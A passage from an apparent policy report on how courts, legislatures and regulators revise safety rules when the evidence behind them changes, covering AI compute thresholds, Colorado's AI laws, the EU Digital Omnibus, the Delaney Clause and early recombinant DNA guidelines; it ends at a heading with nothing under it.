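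The Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change, stay within its statute and give good reasons. The agency does not normally have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. But it must explain the change in more detail if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

Under these requirements, an agency facing political pressure may prefer to present its decision as a change of priorities. If it lifts the compute limit because new studies contradict its original findings, it must give the public a detailed account of the evidence, and a court can examine the findings it cites. If it accepts the original findings but says that it now cares more about economic growth, it may be able to give a shorter explanation. But this makes the retreat easier for outsiders to recognise,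 because the agency has admitted that its view of the danger has not changed.

### EU law

The EU's Court of Justice places the duty to keep up with the evidence on the institutions that make the law. In *Agrarproduktion Staebelow* (2006), a German farm challenged a rule requiring authorities to kill cattle that had grown up alongside an animal with BSE, or mad cow disease. The Court upheld the rule but added that if new information changes the perception of a risk, or shows that milder measures would contain it, the institutions must have the rule amended. This duty falls especially on the Commission, because it proposes EU laws.

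The duty can also apply to what a law leaves out. In *Arcelor* (2008), a steelmaker complained that the EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but not the chemical or aluminium industries, which compete with it. The Court accepted that legislators could start a new and complicated scheme with only some sectors, but held that they had to review that choice at reasonable intervals.

If the hypothetical compute ban were an EU regulation, the developer would have a good argument for changing it but a weak argument that it was invalid. When legislators have to predict uncertain effects, the Court asks whether their assessment was manifestly wrong given the information they had at the time. The ban would pass that test, since the reassuring studies came later. The Commission would have to respond to the studies, but *Staebelow* sets no deadline. The European Parliament and the Council, which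 represents the member states, would still have to agree to an amendment. The duty to respond is more useful if the law lets the Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act, because then fewer people have to agree.

### Treaties

Suppose several countries agree to the ban by treaty, and one of them wants to leave when the reassuring studies appear. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, that country might turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. A country can rely on the article only if all of these conditions hold:

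- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent.
- The change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

Hungary argued at the International Court of Justice that changed circumstances entitled it to end a treaty, and the court rejected the argument. Hungary had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. It suspended work in 1989, citing environmental danger, and announced in 1992 that it was ending the treaty. The changes it cited were the end of communist rule, the project's reduced economic value, and advances in environmental knowledge and law.

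In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the judges rejected each of these grounds. They found that the political changes were not closely enough tied to the treaty's purpose, and that the project had not lost enough value to transform the countries' obligations. They did not consider the new environmental knowledge completely unforeseen, and the treaty had terms that allowed the parties to adapt to it. They held that the treaty was still in force and told Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place, to negotiate and re-examine the environmental effects.

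The part about environmental knowledge would count heavily against a country trying to leave a compute treaty. Everyone who signs such a treaty expects research on AI risk to continue, so a new finding would hardly be unforeseen. A review clause would weaken the country's argument further, because the parties would have expected their knowledge to change and agreed on what to do about it. The country could argue, probably correctly, that the danger was an essential basis of its consent, but it would also have to meet the other conditions.

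### When the evidence shows more danger

The evidence could also change in the opposite direction. Researchers might find that models trained with a tenth of the banned amount of computation can help people make biological weapons, and a campaign group might ask a court to apply the ban to these smaller models.

The group would almost certainly lose. A court can refuse to enforce a statute that goes too far, but it cannot punish conduct that the statute permits, and it would not change the number in the statute. The Constitution also does not require Congress to ban every dangerous model because it has banned some. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the maker of Milnut, which objected that the law did not cover butter substitutes.

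Evidence that smaller models are equally dangerous might even help the developers of large ones. They could argue that it makes no sense to ban their models while the smaller ones remain legal. If a court agreed, it would probably lift the ban on large models, since it could not ban the small ones. Evidence that AI is more dangerous than Congress thought would then have led to the removal of the only restriction in force. This outcome is unlikely under rational-basis review, which is a good reason not to want stricter review in every case.

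Courts have a little more influence over agencies. The D.C. Circuit's *American Horse Protection Association, Inc. v. Lyng* (1987) was about "soring", in which trainers deliberately hurt a show horse's legs to make it step higher. Congress had outlawed the showing of sored horses, and the Department of Agriculture had banned chains heavier than eight or ten ounces, depending on the horse's age. Much like a compute threshold, the weight limit was easy to check, and the department had set it using tests that seemed to show lighter equipment was safe.

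The department then commissioned a study at Auburn University, which ran from 1978 to 1982. Researchers found that ten-ounce chains caused lesions, bleeding and swelling, and that eight-ounce chains caused raw wounds on horses that already had scars. Chains of two, four and six ounces did no harm in the tests. The department drafted stricter rules in 1982 but held them back to give the industry a chance to regulate itself. Two years later an official admitted in a letter that the existing rules appeared inconsistent with both the law and the research.

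When the horse protection group sued, the department offered two sentences saying that it had reviewed the studies and thought the current rules worked best, along with figures showing fewer recorded violations. The D.C. Circuit found this inadequate but did not order a lower limit. It said that courts should force an agency to start making a rule only in the rarest cases, and it told the department to explain itself properly or begin work on new rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recorded that the department refused the request again after the case went back. Decades later, in another dispute about soring rules, the D.C. Circuit (2022) held that the department could not withdraw a newly filed rule without first inviting public comment.

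An agency can extend a restriction more easily. In 2003 the FCC chose not to ban contracts that gave one cable company exclusive access to an apartment building. It later found that the contracts did significant harm that its earlier evidence had not shown, and banned new contracts and the enforcement of existing ones. The D.C. Circuit (2009) upheld the ban. An agency regulating AI with similar powers could lower a compute limit in the same way if it explained what it had learned.

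Courts have occasionally forced an agency to act, as in a dispute over raw milk described in the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Petitions for Rulemaking* (1986). The director of the Centers for Disease Control had called raw milk "inherently unsafe", and in 1984 a senior health official advised a ban on interstate sales. The government did not publish the proposed rule, and the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for one and then sued. The U.S. District Court ordered the government to ban interstate sales, which it did in 1987. The government's experts had already accepted the danger and the remedy, so the judge did not have to settle a scientific dispute. A court asked to lower a compute limit would rarely have such clear evidence.

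## How AI laws and legal thresholds have been changed so far

Courts seldom lift or extend a law because the facts behind it have changed, so revising AI law has fallen to legislatures, presidents and regulators. Since January 2025, a US president has revoked an executive order that contained a compute threshold, Colorado has replaced its AI law before it took effect, and the EU has postponed a large part of its AI Act. The EU has discussed changing its compute threshold for more than a year but has not changed it. New evidence about danger played little part in most of these developments.

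### Colorado's two AI laws

In May 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive AI statute in any US state. It was based on the risk that automated systems can discriminate unlawfully when businesses use them to decide who gets a job, a loan or insurance. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to prevent this. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination they found to the state's Attorney General within 90 days. The legislature has since replaced the whole law with a new one. This is the clearest example so far of a legislature doing so with an AI law, although the original dealt with unfair treatment rather than catastrophe.

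According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis said when he signed the bill that it created a "complex compliance regime" and that legislators should amend it. He soon set up a working group to propose changes. An attempt to amend the law failed in May 2025. In a special session that August, legislators agreed only to move the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

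Elon Musk's AI company xAI then added to the pressure by suing the Attorney General on April 9, 2026. On April 24, the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) links this request to a presidential order that had led the department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Attorney General and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement, and it did so on April 27. The legislature passed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, by an overwhelming majority, and Polis signed it on May 14.

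The new law came almost exactly two years after the first was signed, but only 35 days after xAI sued. The suit was not the only reason for that speed, since the working group had started long before. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the revision to both the litigation and heavy pushback from industry.

Colorado's new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. A deployer must tell people before it uses an automated tool that materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a trained human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The law drops the earlier duty of care, risk-management programme and annual assessment, so companies largely no longer have to look for discrimination in advance.

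Neither law firm attributes the change to a finding that automated decisions discriminate less than legislators had feared. The new statute imposes a duty that costs less to meet, but its other provisions suggest that legislators still believe in the danger. It confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's anti-discrimination law for decisions their tools influenced, and it voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination.

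The case is also weak evidence against the idea that companies which have paid to comply with a rule will defend it. Under the first law, a company had a defence against the Attorney General if it followed a recognised risk-management framework and found and fixed violations itself. Jones Walker says this defence shaped many compliance budgets. The new law drops it, so companies that prepared early lost the legal benefit they had paid for, and their investment did not save the rule. The evidence is weak because the first law never operated, so it had little time to gain supporters.

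The court's order covers both the original law and its replacement. The Attorney General may not start an investigation or enforcement action over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction. xAI doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after the Attorney General adopts final rules implementing the new law. Those rules were still in draft as of October 26, 2026. The statute requires them by January 1, 2027, the same day its duties begin.

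If the Attorney General adopts the rules on that day, xAI can file as late as January 29, and the judge will then need time to decide. The order exempts violations based on when they occur, so the Attorney General could probably never pursue a violation from that January. Colorado's law will be binding, but the Attorney General, its only public enforcer, has agreed not to enforce it for an unknown period. People can still bring discrimination claims under other laws.

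### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, on the premise that failures there can damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. One group, listed in Annex III, includes uses in recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and migration. The other is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for the products.

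The preparations were late, though the danger had not changed by then. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and their systems for checking products. According to the amending law's explanatory recitals, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), these delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

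The EU changed the dates through its ordinary legislative procedure:

- The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, the date given in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).
- Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. By 13 May the institutions had a deal, and the Council promised in a letter to accept it.
- Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June. Two political groups had tabled 14 further amendments, and none passed.
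- The Council adopted the law on 29 June, as Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reported.
- The law entered into force on 27 July.

The process took 250 days, which is fast for EU legislation. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to publication. Even so, the delay came only six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun, so for most of those 250 days companies had to prepare for a deadline that might be postponed.

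The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of tying the duties to the publication of standards. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but they don't fit the stated reason for the delay well. If the standards are late again, the EU will need another law to deal with the same problem, and if they are early, the duties will still not start until the fixed dates.

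According to the recitals, the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That is a fair description of the duties once they apply, but the sixteen-month delay lets more systems avoid them even after they begin. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities are treated separately. A private company's hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for as long as its design stays much the same.

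The postponement happened because the standards and the authorities were not ready, not because of new evidence about risk. Nothing learned about the dangers of automated hiring or credit scoring would have justified a delay on its own.

Other parts of the Omnibus do concern risk. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a "safety component" on the grounds that the old wording could extend the high-risk class beyond what the risk justified. That is the right kind of reason to change a legal trigger, but the recital argues for it without citing any study.

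The best example of a response to new evidence is the ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The 2024 Act prohibited several AI practices but did not mention tools for making such non-consensual images, which have since come into widespread use. The recitals give that development, along with the Act's requirement to keep its list of prohibitions under review, as grounds for the ban. As worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers systems built to produce such material, as well as systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies from 2 December 2026, 28 months after the Act entered into force.

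So lawmakers can add a danger they missed the first time. But this harm was easy to see, its victims were identifiable, and few companies would have wanted to defend the practice in public. Lawmakers would have none of those advantages when responding to disputed laboratory results about biological weapons.

### The EU's compute threshold

The Omnibus left the EU's compute threshold at 10^25 operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Providers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The premise is that training compute identifies the models that deserve this attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for this approach because compute correlates with capabilities and risks, and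 regulators can measure it. The paper treats compute as a first filter, to be followed by closer scrutiny.

The figure dates from 2023, when it did distinguish the most advanced models from the rest. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times as many.

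#### How a provider can rebut the presumption

The Act allows corrections for individual models. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, so the model stays classified as posing systemic risk if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient.

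Writers disagree about what the provider has to prove. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes the test as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, which benchmark results could largely settle. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, because the Act defines systemic risk separately. On that view, a provider could concede that its model is highly capable and still try to show that it poses no systemic risk. That would be much harder, because the provider would have to prove that something won't happen.

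The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold to the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

#### How a delegated act would change the figure

To change the number for everyone, the Commission uses a delegated act. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act tells it to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what might make that necessary. The procedure, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 97*, runs as follows:

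1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts designated by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and immediately notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

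Parliament or the Council can stop a Commission act by objecting to it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts at any time, though acts already in force stay valid. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

This route is easier than the Omnibus because the three institutions don't have to negotiate a text. Parliament and the Council only have to refrain from objecting. Once the Commission has adopted an act, the new figure should apply within three to six months. The weak point is starting the process, because Article 51(3) sets no deadline and no formula for adjusting the figure. The Commission must act when necessary, but it also decides when that is.

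#### Why critics call the figure outdated

Some critics say the threshold catches too many models. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models above 10^25 operations in a list that runs to mid-2025, and it could not rule out another 22. These numbers are approximate because many developers do not disclose their training compute. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. No equally careful count has appeared for late 2026, but the total must be higher now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. The threshold at first covered the few most advanced models, but by then it would also cover many that are years behind them.

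Other critics say that it catches too few. Developers can get the same capability from less training as their methods improve, and they can pass much of a large model's ability to a small one through distillation, in which the small model learns from the large one's outputs. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a compute threshold:

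- fine-tune a smaller model that already exists
- reuse components of existing models
- expand an existing model
- spend more computation when the model answers questions

*Beyond Training* adds that neither the EU threshold nor the former US one attached any obligation to that last kind of computation.

These complaints call for opposite corrections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26, which would shorten the list drastically. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models listed, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26. But each model removed would make the second complaint worse. Lowering the figure would catch more of the small, efficient models, along with many harmless ones. The threshold is outdated, but that alone doesn't show whether the Commission should raise or lower it.

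The standard in Article 51(3) makes this harder, because the "state of the art" is relative. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations was at the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it now, yet it can help a malicious person at least as much as it could then. If the duties exist because models of that ability are dangerous in themselves, better models are no reason to lift them. But three years of experience with GPT-4-level models is evidence for a higher threshold if the duties exist because the newest capabilities bring dangers that nobody has studied yet. The Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models fits this second reading better. A Commission that raised the threshold on that ground would be following the law, but it would not have shown that the models freed from the duties are safe.

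#### Whether the Commission has acted

The Commission has been considering a change to the threshold for more than a year. In July 2025 it was planning to brief member states that September on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments. The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

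Supporters of a change have different reasons. Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch AI's list helps explain the French position, since it includes two models from the French developer Mistral, trained with an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which would both fall below a threshold of 10^26. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision, together with a rebuttal mechanism. Governments that want relief for national companies and scientists who want a better trigger for the rules could end up backing the same delegated act. Outsiders could tell which reason had prevailed only if the Commission published its analysis of the models it was exempting and their capabilities.

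One argument for changing the threshold slowly is that developers plan training runs long in advance, and yearly changes would make it hard to know which rules will apply to the finished model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed regular review periods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service. These would at least make changes predictable. So far the Commission has neither changed the threshold nor committed to a schedule.

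### Federal and state thresholds in the United States

In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 set the first US threshold by requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training, security and safety test results to the federal government. It also required companies to report very large computing clusters. The premise was that models of this size might threaten national security and that the government should hear about them early. No model on the market had exceeded 10^26 operations at the time, as Maldonado notes, so the threshold was based on a forecast.

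President Biden's executive order on AI required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, so the department could have adjusted the 10^26 reporting threshold as evidence came in. This rule made no difference, because President Trump revoked the whole order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. Three days later, a new order described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. That reason was political and economic, and the White House cited no finding that large models were safer than Biden's advisers had thought. There had been little time to make such a finding, since Grok-3, which Maldonado identifies as the first model to pass 10^26, came out the month after the reporting duty ended.

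The compute threshold remained in use after the order ended. California used it in SB 53, and New York and Illinois adopted similar definitions. According to Maldonado, New York's definition also covered distilled models until amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's. The matching rules make compliance simpler. But distillation is a known way to get high capability below a compute threshold, so the evidence on whether the threshold identifies dangerous models favoured keeping the wider definition.

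SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review recent evidence and technical developments each year and recommend to the Legislature whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department cannot change the definitions itself, and the Legislature does not have to vote on its recommendations.

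Even if legislators responded promptly, a change based on the first report would probably not take effect until January 2028, because California's ordinary bills generally take effect on the January 1 after they pass. The exception would be an urgent measure passed by two-thirds of each house. By January 2028, the models described in the report would be more than a year old. Still, the procedure has an advantage over the EU's, where the Commission can put off a decision without explaining why. Once a public agency in California has reported that a definition is out of date, legislators can keep it only by going against a published finding.

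### How long the changes took

Most of these changes resulted from politics, litigation or missing standards, so the times below are a better measure of how long it takes to repeal or delay an AI law than of how quickly lawmakers respond to new evidence about risk. Only the EU's ban on tools for making sexual images of people without their consent clearly responded to new evidence of harm. The EU has not changed its compute threshold, although that rule has the strongest technical case for revision.

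| Change | Period | Time taken | Main reason | New evidence about danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110:** signing to revocation | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | Under 15 months; the revocation itself took a day | Change of president | No |
| **Colorado:** signing of the first law to its replacement | May 2024 to 14 May 2026 | About 24 months | Compliance burden, industry pressure, litigation | No |
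| **Colorado:** xAI's suit to the halt on enforcement | 9 to 27 April 2026 | 18 days | Litigation | No |
| **EU high-risk duties:** proposal to postponement | 19 November 2025 to 27 July 2026 | 250 days | Late standards and national authorities | No |
| **EU ban on non-consensual sexual images:** original Act in force to start of ban | 1 August 2024 to 2 December 2026 | 28 months | Spread of a harm that the Act had not covered | Yes |
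| **EU compute threshold:** reported plan to latest known position | July 2025 to September 2026 | Over 13 months, no change | Growth in training compute, burden on local firms | Partly |
| **California's SB 53:** signing to first report on definitions | September 2025 to 1 January 2027 | 15 months, no change yet | Scheduled annual review | Not yet known |

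## Earlier safety rules whose risk evidence changed

No AI law is old enough to show what happens to a safety rule over several decades. The rules on food additives and genetic engineering are older, and in both fields later research undercut the beliefs behind them. In 1958 the United States banned cancer-causing food additives with a clause that left regulators no room for judgement, and most of that ban still stands. Biologists worried about the dangers of genetic engineering agreed on safety rules in 1975. The US government then issued its own version and began relaxing it less than three years later.

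### A ban at any dose

Under the Delaney Clause, named after New York congressman James Delaney, no food additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals. Congress passed a nearly identical clause for colour additives in 1960. For other hazards, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can consider how much of a substance people consume, but it has to ban any additive it finds to cause cancer, however small the dose.

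The rule was based on the premise that nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen. Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told a House committee this in 1960, according to the history in the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). Other witnesses testified that safe limits were possible, but the committee sided with Flemming. Its report quoted his promise that the administration would ask Congress for more discretion once there was a sound scientific basis for setting limits. The committee had therefore considered what to do if the premise proved wrong, but the promise had no deadline and did not bind later administrations.

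In practice, a ban at any dose covers whatever amounts chemists can detect. In the 1950s they could typically find residues of about one part per million, and by the 1980s they could often find one part per billion or less. The ban therefore came to cover amounts a thousand times smaller, although nobody had changed its wording. Researchers had also tested many more substances. By the cosmetics industry's count, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and, by 1978, 37, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

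Researchers also learned that some chemicals cause tumours in test animals only at very high doses, or through a process that works differently in people. Studies use such doses because a test on a few hundred animals would otherwise miss a rare effect. Regulators began to estimate the risk at low doses by extrapolating from the animal results and combining the answer with data on human exposure. These estimates depend on assumptions, but they gave regulators a way to tell a serious hazard from a negligible one, which Flemming had thought impossible.

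When tests showed that another additive caused cancer, the clause banned it without further action by Congress. But evidence that a carcinogen was harmless at the doses people consumed made no difference, because the clause applied at any dose. An AI law could have the same weakness if it applied to every model that passed a capability test but gave nobody the power to reconsider whether that capability was dangerous.

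### Exceptions for cattle drugs and saccharin

Congress made its first exception in 1962, for animal drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), which farmers used to fatten cattle. DES was a carcinogen, but as the U.S. Department of Justice explains, it left the animal's body quickly and might leave no detectable residue in the meat. The exception therefore depended on how sensitive the tests were. In the early 1970s, better tests detected DES in cattle livers, and after a long legal fight the FDA withdrew approval of the drug in 1979.

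The best-known exception concerned saccharin, then the only artificial sweetener on the US market. In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin, after Canadian researchers found bladder tumours in male rats fed a diet of 5 percent saccharin. Dieters, people with diabetes and the soft-drink industry protested. That November, Congress delayed the ban for 18 months, ordered more research and required a warning label.

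Congress acted within eight months, before the evidence had changed. In 1980 a National Cancer Institute study of about 9,000 people found no overall increase in bladder cancer among users of artificial sweeteners. Later research linked the rat tumours to a gritty deposit that forms in rat urine at high doses but does not form in people. Congress kept renewing the moratorium while this work went on. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991. In 2000 the National Toxicology Program took saccharin off the government's list of suspected carcinogens, and Congress repealed the warning label, 23 years after requiring it.

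The moratorium was a political retreat that later evidence happened to support. It was still better designed than a permanent exemption because it would expire unless Congress renewed it. If the later studies had found a danger to people, Congress could have let the ban go ahead by doing nothing.

### Courts refuse to add an exception

In 1986 the FDA tried to make its own exception by approving two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated a person's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA argued that the law did not apply to trivial risks, and it considered any risk below one in a million trivial.

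The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and the D.C. Circuit assumed that the estimates were accurate. For comparison, it cited an industry figure that eating one peanut containing the permitted level of a mould toxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million risk of liver cancer. The red dye's estimated risk was about a ninth of that. If all of the roughly 240 million people in the United States at the time had used the red dye, the worst-case estimate would imply about 27 cancers over their lifetimes. For the orange dye, it would imply about a one-in-80 chance of a single case nationwide.

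The court nevertheless ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance", because the clause's wording was strict and the House committee had rejected a proposal to let scientists approve tiny amounts of a carcinogen. The judges also saw that the clause could make people less safe. A company forced to give up a cancer-causing dye with a risk of one in 20 million could legally switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and carries a risk of one in 10 million. The court thought the time for Congress to reconsider "may well have arrived", but Congress has never changed the clause for colours.

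A similar conflict over pesticides had much larger economic stakes. One law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allow cancer-causing residues on raw crops if the benefits outweighed the risks. But if processing concentrated a residue above the limit for the raw crop, the residue counted as a food additive and came under the Delaney Clause. A farmer might then be allowed to use a pesticide on tomatoes to be sold fresh but not on tomatoes to be processed. In 1987, the National Research Council published a report on these rules, *Regulating Pesticides in Food: The Delaney Paradox*.

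The EPA had approved four pesticides for processed food when there was no evidence that they caused cancer. In 1988 it found that they did, but it kept the approvals because it considered the risk negligible. A federal appeals court rejected that decision in July 1992, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might have to be withdrawn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who had run the agency, warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones.

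The ruling gave farmers, food companies and pesticide makers a strong reason to seek a new law, while health and environmental groups wanted better protection for children. Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act in 1996, with no votes against it in the House. The Act relaxed the rule on tiny cancer risks by taking pesticide residues out of the Delaney Clause, and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" for both raw and processed food. It made other parts of pesticide law stricter, normally requiring an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children and giving the EPA ten years to review every existing limit.

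| What the clause threatened | Start of the conflict | Response by Congress | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cattle drugs such as DES** | Delaney Clause, 1958 | Exception, 1962 | 4 years |
| **Saccharin** | FDA announces a ban, March 1977 | Moratorium, November 1977 | 8 months |
| **Pesticides in processed food** | *Les v. Reilly*, July 1992 | New standard, August 1996 | 4 years |
| **Colour additives** | *Public Citizen v. Young*, October 1987 | None | 39 years by late 2026 |

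For pesticides, 38 years passed between the original clause and its replacement. The strength of the evidence does not explain these differences well. The FDA had very reassuring risk estimates for the two dyes, whereas Congress kept saccharin on the market before the reassuring studies existed. But millions of people wanted saccharin, and few would have noticed the loss of two cosmetic dyes.

### Red No. 3

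The government first approved Red No. 3 for food in 1907. In 1990 the FDA ended its use in cosmetics because the dye had caused thyroid tumours in rats, but left the approvals for food and oral medicines in place. In 2022 the Center for Science in the Public Interest and other groups petitioned the agency to revoke those approvals too.

The FDA granted the petition in an order in the Federal Register (2025). The agency found that the dye causes tumours in male rats through a hormonal process that has little relevance to people. Studies had found no cancer from the dye in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The dose at which male rats showed no related thyroid effects was more than 140 times the highest estimated human intake. The FDA concluded that Red No. 3 met the ordinary safety standard for colours, but that the Delaney Clause still required the agency to revoke the approvals. The order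 takes effect for food on January 15, 2027, and for swallowed medicines a year later.

The agency had therefore left the dye in food for 35 years after finding that it caused cancer in rats. The clause dictated the agency's decision but left it some control over the timing. There were similar delays for dyes already in use when Congress passed the 1960 law. Congress let them stay on the market for two and a half years while companies tested them, and the FDA extended that period to almost three decades for some of them. An agency bound by a strict rule can still delay, and delay is harder for the public to evaluate than a reasoned exception.

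### The case for leaving no discretion

Flemming denied that the clause prevented scientists from using their judgement, since they could still decide which tests were appropriate and whether a substance caused cancer. He wanted no discretion beyond that because, in 1960, scientists had no reliable way to choose a safe dose. His position was reasonable then, but the gap in knowledge it depended on later narrowed.

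Another defence of an absolute rule is still persuasive. A risk estimate requires many assumptions, and the D.C. Circuit noted that choosing among them is partly a matter of policy. An agency under pressure from industry can choose assumptions that make a product look safe, and outsiders may struggle to show that it chose badly. Under an absolute rule, a company has to persuade Congress in public to change it. The same argument applies to AI developers, who usually choose and run many of the tests on their own models.

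Defenders also point out that a mistaken ban can do very little harm. Delaney said that colours had no value except "so-called eye appeal", and manufacturers can usually find another dye. This is a good argument for banning Red No. 3 even if the risk is tiny, but it is much weaker for pesticides. It also assumes the replacement is at least as safe. An absolute rule makes most sense when the product is easy to replace and the people who judge the evidence are open to pressure.

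### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into bacteria, which copied it. Some people feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen, so the risk was only suspected.

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. They proposed that the pause last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new DNA from spreading.

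About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They had little new evidence about the hazards, but they ended the pause under its other condition because they thought they could contain most experiments. They recommended stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous and advised against a few. They also recommended starting with high standards of protection and changing them as assessments of the risk changed.

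The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with airlocks, and required weakened bacteria for many experiments. For example, researchers who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria needed the most secure laboratory and a specially weakened strain. They could use a somewhat less secure laboratory only if animal tests had confirmed that the strain was weak.

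#### What the experiments found

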